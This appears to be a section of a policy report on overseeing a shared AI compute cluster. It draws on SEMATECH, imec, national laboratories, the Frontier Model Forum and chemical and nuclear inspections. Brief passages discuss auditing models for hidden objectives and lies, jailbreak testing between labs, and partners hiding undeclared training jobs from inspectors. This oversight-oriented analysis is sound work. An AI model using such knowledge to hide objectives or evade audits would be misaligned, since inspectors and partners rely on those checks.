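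#### Who may see what the inspectors saw

After inspectors ask for a company's secrets, others may ask for them too, as a dispute in Britain shows. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to ask for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company's research. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and repeated the company's reason for the redactions. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

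Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. A, B and C would face the same argument as soon as one of their parliaments asked what its country's money was paying for. They would be wise to decide before then whether legislators may read the inspectors' evidence, and under what conditions.

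### Reading the purpose of a job

Nobody can reliably tell a job's purpose from its outline, which is the main objection to checking workloads from outside. The first three steps of the ladder would not distinguish an assistant that favours A's firms from a fair one.

Tests might reveal a hidden bias if it shows up often enough. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team that had the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Inspectors would probably need the code and data, and perhaps the weights, to find a bias that A has hidden well. However, one experiment with a few teams cannot establish how often questioning alone would fail.

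Their own experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what it is looking for. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how many questions they could ask and how much of each model they could see.

| Auditor's task | Models examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger auditor |
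| Detect a developer who substitutes a false answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing inside the model |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Seeing one inner layer; more layers added little |

The first task resembles a check for an open bias towards A's firms, so inspectors could often ask more questions instead of demanding the weights. If they suspected A of sending them false answers, they would need to see inside the model. However, most of the models studied were tiny compared with A's assistant, and the researchers, unlike real inspectors, knew the right answers when they trained their auditors.

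In some cases, inspectors could not tell what a model is for even from its weights. If B trains a model to find weaknesses in software, the code, data and weights could be identical whether B wants to repair its own programs or break into other people's. Inspectors would have to track how B uses the finished model, such as which programs it examines and who receives the results. They could also ask B's engineers, who are likely to know its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well for many kinds of claims.

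Opening every job would drive away partners with valuable methods, but inspectors could open a random selection. If they opened one training job in ten, and A put its bias into eight separate jobs, the chance that they would open at least one of the eight is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

They would still have to recognise the bias when they saw it. If A put the whole bias into one job, the chance would fall to 10%. The partners could open all the largest jobs and sample the rest, with managed access to limit what inspectors look at. A random inspection also casts no suspicion on the job's owner, which would make it easier for B to accept.

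The four positions therefore differ on whether competitors keep to shared rules when they would gain by breaking them, whether inspectors can find what they are looking for without seeing commercial secrets, and how far partners can rely on technical checks when someone with money and skilled engineers is trying to defeat them.

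## How competing firms have shared research facilities

Rival chipmakers have shared laboratories since the 1980s, and companies with valuable secrets use public accelerators and supercomputers alongside university scientists. Their experience gives some idea of what competitors will show one another and who checks that they follow the rules.

### SEMATECH's move from recipes to machines

In 1987 and 1988, 14 American chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium, because they were losing the world market to Japanese companies. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* puts its budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the US Defense Department. The consortium admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away NEC, a Japanese chipmaker with a factory in the United States.

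A chip factory, or "fab", builds circuits on discs of silicon in hundreds of steps. The recipe for those steps largely determines how many chips work, and therefore what each one costs. SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop such recipes together in a fab of their own. They wanted to make circuits with features 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) wide in 1989, 0.5 in 1991 and 0.35 in 1993. *A Report to Congress* (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1989), which lists these targets, estimates that reaching 0.35 microns would put them six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign chipmakers. SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for sale, so it would not compete with its members.

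In April 1989 SEMATECH approved a new operating plan that cut back its early manufacturing work, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by 1991 SEMATECH's managers were sending much of the money directly to makers of chip-making equipment.

A common explanation for SEMATECH's shift to equipment is that its members did not want to give rivals their manufacturing recipes. Work on equipment required much less disclosure. Intel and AMD could both gain from a better etching machine without revealing how they used it. But American equipment makers were also losing customers to Japanese ones, so the members had reason to help their suppliers even if they had been willing to share recipes. Critics called the shift a failure, while many chip executives thought SEMATECH was now on the right track.

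In *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology*, GAO found that SEMATECH's members gained useful know-how from joint projects to improve and test equipment, and from the employees they lent to the consortium.

Partners in an AI cluster could choose joint projects in the same way. A, B and C could work together to improve the cooling or the software that restarts a job after a chip fails. They could also pay a chip supplier to build the counters that the oversight body uses to measure chip-hours. None of this would reveal B's training recipe, and all three would know how the counters work.

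#### What economists found

Flamm and Wang knew of only three earlier studies of SEMATECH's effects that were at all rigorous. In one, the economists Irwin and Klenow examined chipmakers' research spending from 1971 to 1993 and estimated that membership slightly reduced it relative to sales, though the result was only marginally significant. They concluded that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. If so, companies trusted the joint results enough to drop their own projects, which would be good evidence that they were really sharing research.

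Flamm and Wang object that sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two chipmakers each need $60 million of preliminary research and $30 million of private development to make a product that will earn $80 million. Working alone, each would spend $90 million to earn $80 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $60 million in total and both go ahead. Sharing therefore raises their combined spending from nothing to $120 million. By itself, a change in spending is weak evidence of how much members told one another.

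Horrigan studied share prices after SEMATECH announced technical results. Prices rose for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but hardly moved for specialist chipmakers such as Intel. Some companies outside the consortium also seemed to benefit, so the members could not keep all the gains.

The members' willingness to pay is simpler evidence that they thought SEMATECH was worth the money. Three of them left in 1992, for various reasons, but when federal funding ended in 1996, the rest kept funding it and contributed more than they had before. According to Flamm and Wang, the members still competed on their own research and tried to keep it from spreading.

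Government oversight of SEMATECH covered the consortium itself. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, supervised its activities, and GAO thought this supervision was generally seen as helpful. Nobody needed to inspect Intel's own factories for a better manufacturing process it had withheld. A member that contributed little might annoy the others but did not endanger them, whereas a hidden job run by B on the shared AI cluster could endanger A and C.

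### How imec divides results among chipmakers

imec is a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, with its own fab. It had more than 600 industrial partners in 2021, according to an article that The Republic of Agora (2024) republished. They contribute money, materials, know-how and experts to joint research on technologies for future generations of chips. Partners can also use imec's fab for projects of their own.

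imec's contracts with chipmakers divide the results according to who may use them. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of result | Who may use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General results of a research programme | All partners in that programme | How a new material behaves when etched |
| Results of work with one partner | imec and that partner | A process adapted to the partner's machines |
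| Results tied to one partner's products | That partner alone | The settings for its next chip |

Competing chipmakers have several reasons to accept these terms. Research on new generations of chips is very expensive, and slides by imec (2010) present its programme as a way to share the cost. The slides also place shared work early in a technology's life, when many options are still open. A company loses little if a rival learns about ten materials before anyone knows which will work. Each company can later develop its own product from the material that works and keep that research to itself. imec also sells no chips, so its partners do not have to trust a competitor with the fab.

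Joint work is difficult to separate from private work done at the same time. ITER distinguishes background from generated intellectual property. imec's *FAQ about Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)*, written for a separate programme called imec.icon, adds "sideground", which is knowledge that a partner develops during a project but not as part of it. In the AI cluster, a cheaper training method that B discovered on its private chips would be sideground, and B would owe A and C nothing for it. B would still be tempted to pass off a joint discovery as private work.

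The partners' own projects in imec's fab resemble private jobs on an AI cluster more closely than anything at SEMATECH does. The fab's staff need to know a good deal about each partner's process, but the partner's competitors don't. In practice this is inspector-only access, except that the staff's job is to make the process work. They would notice if a partner used more machine time than it had booked, but they would have no particular reason to ask what the finished chip was for.

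### Publish for free, or pay and keep the results

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays, which scientists use to study, for example, how a possible drug fits into a protein. The US Department of Energy owns several, along with supercomputers and other large machines that outside researchers can apply to use.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Differences between non-proprietary and proprietary research* describes the usual terms. Researchers who intend to publish pay nothing for machine time. A company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost and, with limited exceptions, owns its data and inventions, according to the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*. Berkeley Lab's staff take no part in a paying company's research, so fewer people learn its secrets.

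*Sample Agreements*, a guide to these contracts, says a company can bring secret data or software to a free project as long as the output is open. An AI company could similarly use a secret tool to clean its data and still publish the model it trained, although outsiders would find it harder to check how the tool had changed the data.

Even companies that pay in full must disclose something. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Open Data User Agreement Sample* requires a "functional non-proprietary description" of their work, which the laboratory needs to operate the machine. The *Proprietary User Agreement* of NERSC, a Californian centre whose terms are especially relevant to an AI cluster because it runs supercomputers, requires more disclosure. A paying user's title and scope of work are open to the public, and the user must agree with the centre on a "meaningful list" of results to release.

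Paying users must also follow the safety rules. At Argonne's synchrotron, teams describe their samples and the hazards on a form before an experiment begins. A drug company can write that it is bringing a few milligrams of a non-toxic protein crystal without naming the drug. This works because staff can judge whether the sample is poisonous or explosive without knowing why the company is studying it.

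AI jobs are harder to describe in this way. B may not know how good its model will be at hacking until after training. "Training a language model on 30,000 chips for 60 days" might satisfy NERSC's rule on titles and scope, but A and C would learn almost nothing from it about whether the model is dangerous. The partners would need to add a rule requiring each firm to report what its model can do once it is trained, and to update its declaration if the purpose changes.

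A company could cheat at these laboratories too, by promising to publish in return for free time and then keeping the results secret. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* requires non-paying users to give notice before they do any proprietary research, so that they can sign the right contract first. If no paper appears, the laboratory can ask why and turn down the next proposal, which gives regular users a reason to be honest. But this check depends on a promised paper, and B would never have promised one for its undeclared job.

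#### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

EuroHPC, through which the EU and its member states jointly buy and run supercomputers, offers a similar choice. Researchers can get computing time for free, in some cases on condition that they publish, and companies pay for commercial use. The machines were meant mainly for research, and the regulation that the EU adopted for EuroHPC in 2021 limited commercial use, including secret work, to 20% of the EU's share of the time on each machine.

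The planned AI gigafactories would reverse these proportions, with private investors providing most of the money and public funding buying a share of the computing time. Governments could require users of the public share to publish, but a company that had financed part of the site would be unlikely to accept the same requirement for its own computing jobs.

NERSC's rule would suit such a site better than a general duty to publish, if the site's owners changed the timing. Competitors could learn what firm B is building from a public title such as "assistant for hospital billing". The operator could record the title and scope before the job starts, show them to the oversight body, and publish them a few months after the job ends. B would still commit to a description in advance, and others could later compare it with the product B released.

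### What AI developers have shared with one another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already released. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI then used Anthropic's models through a public interface, much as a customer would.

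OpenAI reported both favourable and unfavourable results for its competitor's Claude models. They were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. They were worse at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, although in one of these tests they performed as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts.

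This is encouraging evidence that a competitor can judge fairly, at least when both sides publish and each can answer the other. But the companies exchanged access to finished products, which they could do without handing over weights, training data or unreleased models. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time it published, so the results covered models that were no longer its best. A and C could test B's chatbot on the same terms, but they would learn nothing about a job still running on the cluster.

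In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on another plan for mutual testing, a closer arrangement that apparently failed. OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as drafting contracts but then gave up for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), an article for investors based on a summary of the reporting.

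Ehsan suggests that trade secrets, copying and legal liability were obstacles. A tester could train a cheaper model on the answers it collected, and people harmed later could use a rival's written warning to a company as evidence in court. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them ended the deal. Liability would also concern partners in a shared cluster, and one might prefer that another's engineers never write down what they found.

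Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Stan's (2026) account of Reuters' reporting, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about risks, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three subjects:

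- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as groups that try to break into a company's systems;
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons.

By February 2026 the Forum's members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The agreement does not require them to share training recipes or declare their workloads.

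It also limits how companies may use what they learn. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving defences and testing models. If a rival shares a jailbreak, a company may use it to repair its own model but not to advertise against the rival. This rule is hard to enforce when the information has other uses. If Google tells Meta that a new model is much better at hacking, Meta's engineers also learn that such an improvement is possible, and they can't forget it when they return to ordinary work.

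It is unclear who would notice a breach. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the members enforce it. The Forum reports that sharing has led to safety improvements, but it has published no count of what each company contributed. A member could benefit from the others' discoveries without disclosing its own.

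The three largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also cooperated against outsiders. According to the marketing article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, they began in April 2026 to share methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. Each company protects its own business by helping the others, so it has little reason to hold back. A, B and C would probably cooperate just as readily against an outsider who attacked the cluster, but that would not show that they would report on one another.

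The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear that sharing will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents. The same concern applies to partners in a cluster. If B's engineers find a flaw that lets one partner read another's memory, everyone benefits from hearing about it at once, but B might stay silent if the report could lead to a fine for its own past carelessness. The partners could set up a way to report such flaws without penalty, and leave the investigation of hidden jobs to inspectors.

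#### A planned standards body

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an organisation to set standards for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members.

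In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plans, 李 reports that the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. This comes closer to policing than anything the Forum has described. But the reports set out no enforcement powers, and Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments.

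### What competition law allows rivals to tell one another

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit output. Exchanging information can help them coordinate in these ways without an open agreement. If A and C each know when the other will launch a product and how many chips it has reserved to serve customers, they can avoid a price war by launching in different months. A detailed register of workloads, open to all partners, would give them this information.

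American companies once hesitated to do research together because of antitrust laws. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 with making SEMATECH possible. Under the act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Someone who wins an antitrust case can normally claim three times their loss, but only the actual loss if the venture has notified the government.

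The act does not cover exchanges about costs, sales and prices unless the joint research reasonably requires them. A, B and C could probably defend joint work on cooling or on a shared assistant, but they would have more trouble defending a monthly meeting to go through one another's plans for new products.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including some exchanges of information. The EU exempts many joint research agreements, but generally only if all the parties have full access to the joint results and any competitors among them together hold no more than a quarter of the market. A cluster owned by three mid-sized economies would easily meet the market-share limit if their companies were small, but one that included several of the leading AI companies might not.

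These laws give partners another reason to prefer inspector-only access, because an inspector's report that B stayed within its share would not help A and C coordinate with B. Publishing the details after a product launch is less risky than sharing them before.

#### The dispute over AI companies in 2026

AI company leaders' calls for slower development in September 2026 raised concerns under competition law. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts thought a coordinated industry-wide pause could break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, by restricting output. A lawsuit soon accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to a slowdown that might harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made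 illegal agreement*, 2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' cooperation or grant waivers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July to give AI companies some protection when they cooperate on security risks. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines may share sensitive information for safety, and the US government has also made clear that companies can warn one another about cyberattacks.

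Opponents suspected a different motive. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". Both criticisms apply more strongly to a pause or industry standards than to sharing jailbreaks, which does customers no harm.

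The oversight body's power to pause a job would need careful limits. If A and C could vote to stop B's training run, they could delay a competitor's product and claim safety as the reason. B might sue them, possibly with good grounds. The founding contract should state what justifies a pause, and staff with no stake in any partner's products should decide whether a case meets that test.

### Who would catch a partner that cheats

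Most of these arrangements divide results or limit how members may use them, but few make anyone responsible for checking whether a member is lying.

| Arrangement | How a member could cheat | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Keep its best ideas at home | Other members, if its staff contributed little |
| imec | Call a joint discovery private work | imec's researchers who worked on it |
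| Free time at a synchrotron | Promise to publish, then keep the results | The laboratory, when no paper appears |
| Paid time at a synchrotron | Bring a sample that it did not describe | Safety staff |
| Tests of a competitor's models | Train a model on the answers | The competitor, if it monitors use |
| Frontier Model Forum | Use safety information to improve its products | Perhaps nobody |

Synchrotron staff come closest to policing their users, because they control the machine and can refuse to start an experiment. An AI cluster's operator has the same power over the chips, and could reject any job submitted without a declaration of its purpose. But the operator could not check that declaration as easily as a synchrotron's safety officer can look at a sample.

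SEMATECH and imec show that competitors can cooperate for decades without much policing. Conditions were favourable, since each member lost little if another held something back, and any member could leave. Their record supports sharing the cluster's costs and some early research, but it is much weaker support for trusting partners to be honest about their private jobs, where one partner's deception could seriously harm the others.

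Exclusion could still be a useful penalty, as it is for a scientist who wants to return to a synchrotron. If the partners caught B hiding a job and suspended it for 90 days, B would lose 75.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $189 million to replace at the assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. With a 10% chance of being caught, B would expect to lose about $19 million, compared with $5 million if the partners only took a share of its $50 million hidden model.

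But if A and C could use B's chips during the suspension, they would gain $189 million worth of computing by finding B guilty. The partners should therefore leave the verdict to the oversight body and agree in advance that a suspended partner's chips will go to someone else, such as university researchers.

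## How inspectors have worked in plants that hold commercial secrets

For almost thirty years, international inspectors have entered chemical plants whose owners want to keep their processes secret from competitors. Other inspectors have checked uranium enrichment plants that use secret machines. A plan to inspect biological laboratories and drug factories failed in 2001, partly because of fears for commercial secrets.

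### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but not the ordinary chemicals that could go into them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Member states must declare the plants that make or use such chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to check.

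The inspectors must check whether the declaration is accurate, whether any chemicals are missing, and whether the plant secretly makes substances with almost no use except as weapons. The company mostly wants to hide other things, such as reaction temperatures, catalysts and the prices its customers pay.

Chemical companies told governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, long before the first inspection, that they supported a ban on chemical weapons. Several governments also tested inspections in working plants during the negotiations. In the United States, the major companies backed the treaty even though trade secrets were their main worry about inspections, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress. They worried that inspectors might come from competing countries and notice more than they needed to. The study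 concluded that companies could manage this risk if they prepared well, and that inspections might add little to it, because a spy had many other ways to steal a secret. The companies could also hope the treaty would make it easier to export to other members.

Inspections are now routine. OPCW announced its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). It carried out 200 in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). OPCW still inspects most plants very rarely. When it inspected its 1,000th plant of the lowest-risk type, nearly 5,000 sites worldwide were open to inspection. At 200 inspections a year, it would inspect each site about once in 25 years if it chose sites at random, but it inspects riskier plants more often.

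#### How managed access works

Managed access lets a company cover its secrets if it can answer the inspectors' question in some other way. The fullest rules are for challenge inspections, in which one member asks OPCW to search a site in another member's territory at as little as 12 hours' notice. They appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and work as follows:

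1. Staff brief the inspectors about the site and point out anything sensitive that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.
2. The inspectors write a plan. The host may suggest changes, and the two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may go in each place.
3. The host covers what it wants to protect. It may clear papers from offices, put shrouds over equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
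4. For everything it has covered, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it does not serve a banned purpose. It might lift part of a shroud, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
5. The inspectors report what they found and how much access they had. The host may ask OPCW to keep confidential details out of the version that it circulates, but OPCW decides.

If a site has many similar buildings or filing cabinets, the host can let the inspectors choose a few at random instead of opening them all.

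The host decides what to cover, and inspectors cannot remove a shroud, but they decide whether the other evidence convinces them. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide from the British office that handles inspections, explains that if a company withholds records during a routine inspection, or keeps inspectors out of areas they need to see, the inspectors can record an "uncertainty". This suggests to every member of the treaty that the country is breaking it. In Britain the company may also face prosecution. Findings of uncertainty are very rare.

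UKNA also warns companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. This gives chemical companies a reason not to claim secrecy too freely. In the earlier example of exempt jobs on the AI cluster, most honest owners claimed secrecy, so the claims revealed little. Partners in a cluster could create the same incentive to limit such claims by letting inspectors report that B had not shown enough, even when nobody could prove that B had broken a rule.

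Challenge inspections are the weak point. According to UKNA, no member has ever requested one, so governments have tested the most demanding form of managed access only in exercises. The Office of Technology Assessment expected routine inspections to make challenges at declared plants largely unnecessary. But a government may hesitate to accuse another in public, and C might hesitate to accuse A if A hosts the cluster.

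#### Checking quantities instead of recipes

Much of an inspector's work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant declares that it bought 500 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year, turned 480 tonnes into a pesticide and has 15 tonnes in store. The inspectors compare records of purchases, sales, stocks and waste to find out where the other five tonnes went. They learn roughly how much raw material the plant needs for each tonne of pesticide, which may be sensitive, but not how the process works. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe applies the same idea to chip-hours.

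Inspections sometimes include sampling too. UKNA says that the plant's own staff collect the samples while the inspectors watch, and that the analysis takes place on site if possible. If the host limits the analysis to listed chemicals, the inspectors learn little more than whether each one is present.

A test of this kind misses any chemical that is not on the list, even if the treaty bans its use as a weapon. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also make and that is not on the treaty's lists. OPCW's Director-General pointed out that using any toxic chemical to kill still breaches the treaty, because the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose.

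#### What happens to the information afterwards

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows inspectors to request only the information they need and bars them from recording anything unrelated that they come across. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. They may see a piece of information only if they need it for their work, and some documents stay locked up at the plant. According to UKNA, before an inspection team leaves Britain, officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives.

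The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must give a country at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gains access to confidential information about that country. But the OPCW accepts no liability if its staff leak a secret. A special commission considers disputes between a country and the OPCW over a breach, so a company would probably have to persuade its government to take up the case.

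The Confidentiality Commission had never handled a dispute by 2016 (OPCW, 2016). Its members were still practising on invented cases in 2024, according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). This is encouraging, but companies may still have lost secrets. A company may never discover that a competitor learned about its catalyst from an inspector, or it may stay silent to avoid drawing attention to the loss.

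OPCW has recorded one serious leak, which did not involve a company. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerns two former inspectors and an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. One of them, against instructions, had asked university professors for an engineering study and given them a USB drive of documents from OPCW's most secret category. The other kept discussing secret material with staff after he left. Both refused to cooperate with the investigation. Neither seems to have acted for money, since their dispute with OPCW was about what had happened in Douma. B might therefore worry about inspectors with strong convictions as well as inspectors bribed by a competitor.

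Outsiders also try to break in. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026. It also blocked an advanced attack of a type that can reach confidential files.

#### When secrecy keeps members in the dark

Secrecy has caused more visible trouble among OPCW's members than inside the plants. *The Future BTWC Organisation* (Feakes, 1999) examines OPCW's first year and a half. Governments had marked 93% of the pages of their declarations as classified, and 78% of the 292 final inspection reports fell into the two most secret categories. Some members of the Executive Council, which oversees OPCW for the member states, complained that they received too little detail to judge whether others were complying. India and South Korea replied that members also had legitimate security concerns. OPCW began to give the Council longer reports, some classified.

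The inspectors had been inside the plants, but governments wanted to see the grounds for their conclusions. A and C would be in a similar position if the oversight body told them only that B's job "complies". They could agree beforehand on a standard report that lists the checks the inspectors made and those B refused, without describing B's methods.

Inspections of declared plants also do little to reveal what a country has not declared. Since Syria joined the treaty in 2013, the OPCW has found 26 problems with its declarations, of which 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in its weapons programme. Syria's government was hiding weapons rather than a commercial recipe, but inspectors face the same difficulty with B's undeclared job.

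### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no means of checking compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add some. Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the chairman of the talks, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text in March 2001. It would have required countries to declare certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine factories, and accept visits to them. It would also have allowed international teams to investigate sites under suspicion.

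Inspectors would have had to judge whether a laboratory or factory was working on a vaccine or a weapon. Companies wanted to protect their production methods and the microbes they had bred or engineered to make drugs. As under the chemical treaty, the host could have taken measures to protect confidential information.

The United States rejected the proposed Biological Weapons Protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator said that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals 2001) adds a fear that the protocol would weaken international export controls. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following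 U.S. Rejection*).

#### How much did commercial secrets matter?

Commercial secrecy was one of at least four American objections, along with doubts about effectiveness, the risk to biodefence, and export controls. The objection was sincere, since the American drug industry had opposed routine visits. But the United States had ratified the chemical treaty four years earlier despite similar fears in the chemical industry, so commercial secrecy alone was probably not enough to make it refuse.

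Biology also made inspections less reliable and riskier for companies' secrets. A few vials of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so a factory's records can balance even after someone has taken enough to start making a weapon. A biological sample can also reveal far more than a chemical one, because it may contain the complete genome of a microbe that a company spent years improving, and anyone who can grow the microbe doesn't need the company's notes. Inspectors could have limited what they learned by testing only for the genes of anthrax, for example, but a positive result would not have proved a violation, since a factory that makes anthrax vaccine has good reason to keep anthrax.

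Under these conditions inspectors learn less about weapons and more about secrets, so Mahley could complain of both. Critics of the American decision to reject the protocol thought he exaggerated. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, had warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake". It argued that the protocol's confidentiality provisions placed no undue burden on the United States, and that the protocol would make secret weapons work more difficult and less attractive. James Leonard, a former American arms-control negotiator, made a more modest case in Congress two weeks before the decision. According to the summary of his testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001), Leonard conceded that the protocol had clear imperfections but thought that completing it would make the country safer.

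Mahley and his critics were partly answering different questions. Mahley asked whether inspectors could establish that a country was complying, and they probably could not. His critics asked whether inspectors would make cheating harder. Before partners in a cluster judge whether an oversight body is worth the risk to their secrets, they should decide whether they expect it to establish compliance or to make cheating harder.

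### Brief visits to centrifuge halls

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the slightly lighter atoms of uranium-235, which sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from the rest. One machine separates very little, so factories connect many of them in "cascades". The same machines can produce uranium with the 3% to 5% uranium-235 that most power stations need or the about 90% that a bomb typically needs.

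Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to find out whether a factory was enriching uranium beyond the declared level, processing undeclared uranium, or diverting some of its product. The owners had reason to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls, because the secret centrifuge design was worth a lot of money to competitors and could help another country build a bomb. B has similar commercial and security reasons to protect its weights.

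*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that agreement on a common approach to inspecting gas centrifuge enrichment plants took more than a decade, largely because of disputes over entry to the sensitive areas. The project began in November 1980 and brought together the six countries that held centrifuge technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany), the IAEA, and Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites in the European Community. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* explains that they chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years of study.

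Inspectors did most of their work outside the halls that held the machines, weighing and sampling the uranium that entered and left. A limited number of times a year, they could also demand entry to a hall, and the operator had to let them in within about two hours. They followed an agreed route and did not look inside the machines.

On these visits inspectors could see whether anyone had rearranged the pipes between cascades, which is one way to reach a higher enrichment. They could also hold detectors against a pipe. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a measurement from outside can show whether the gas is enriched to the level used in power stations or far above it, without revealing how the centrifuge works. In the 1990s the IAEA also began wiping surfaces with cloths, because tiny particles of uranium can show what a plant enriched months or years before.

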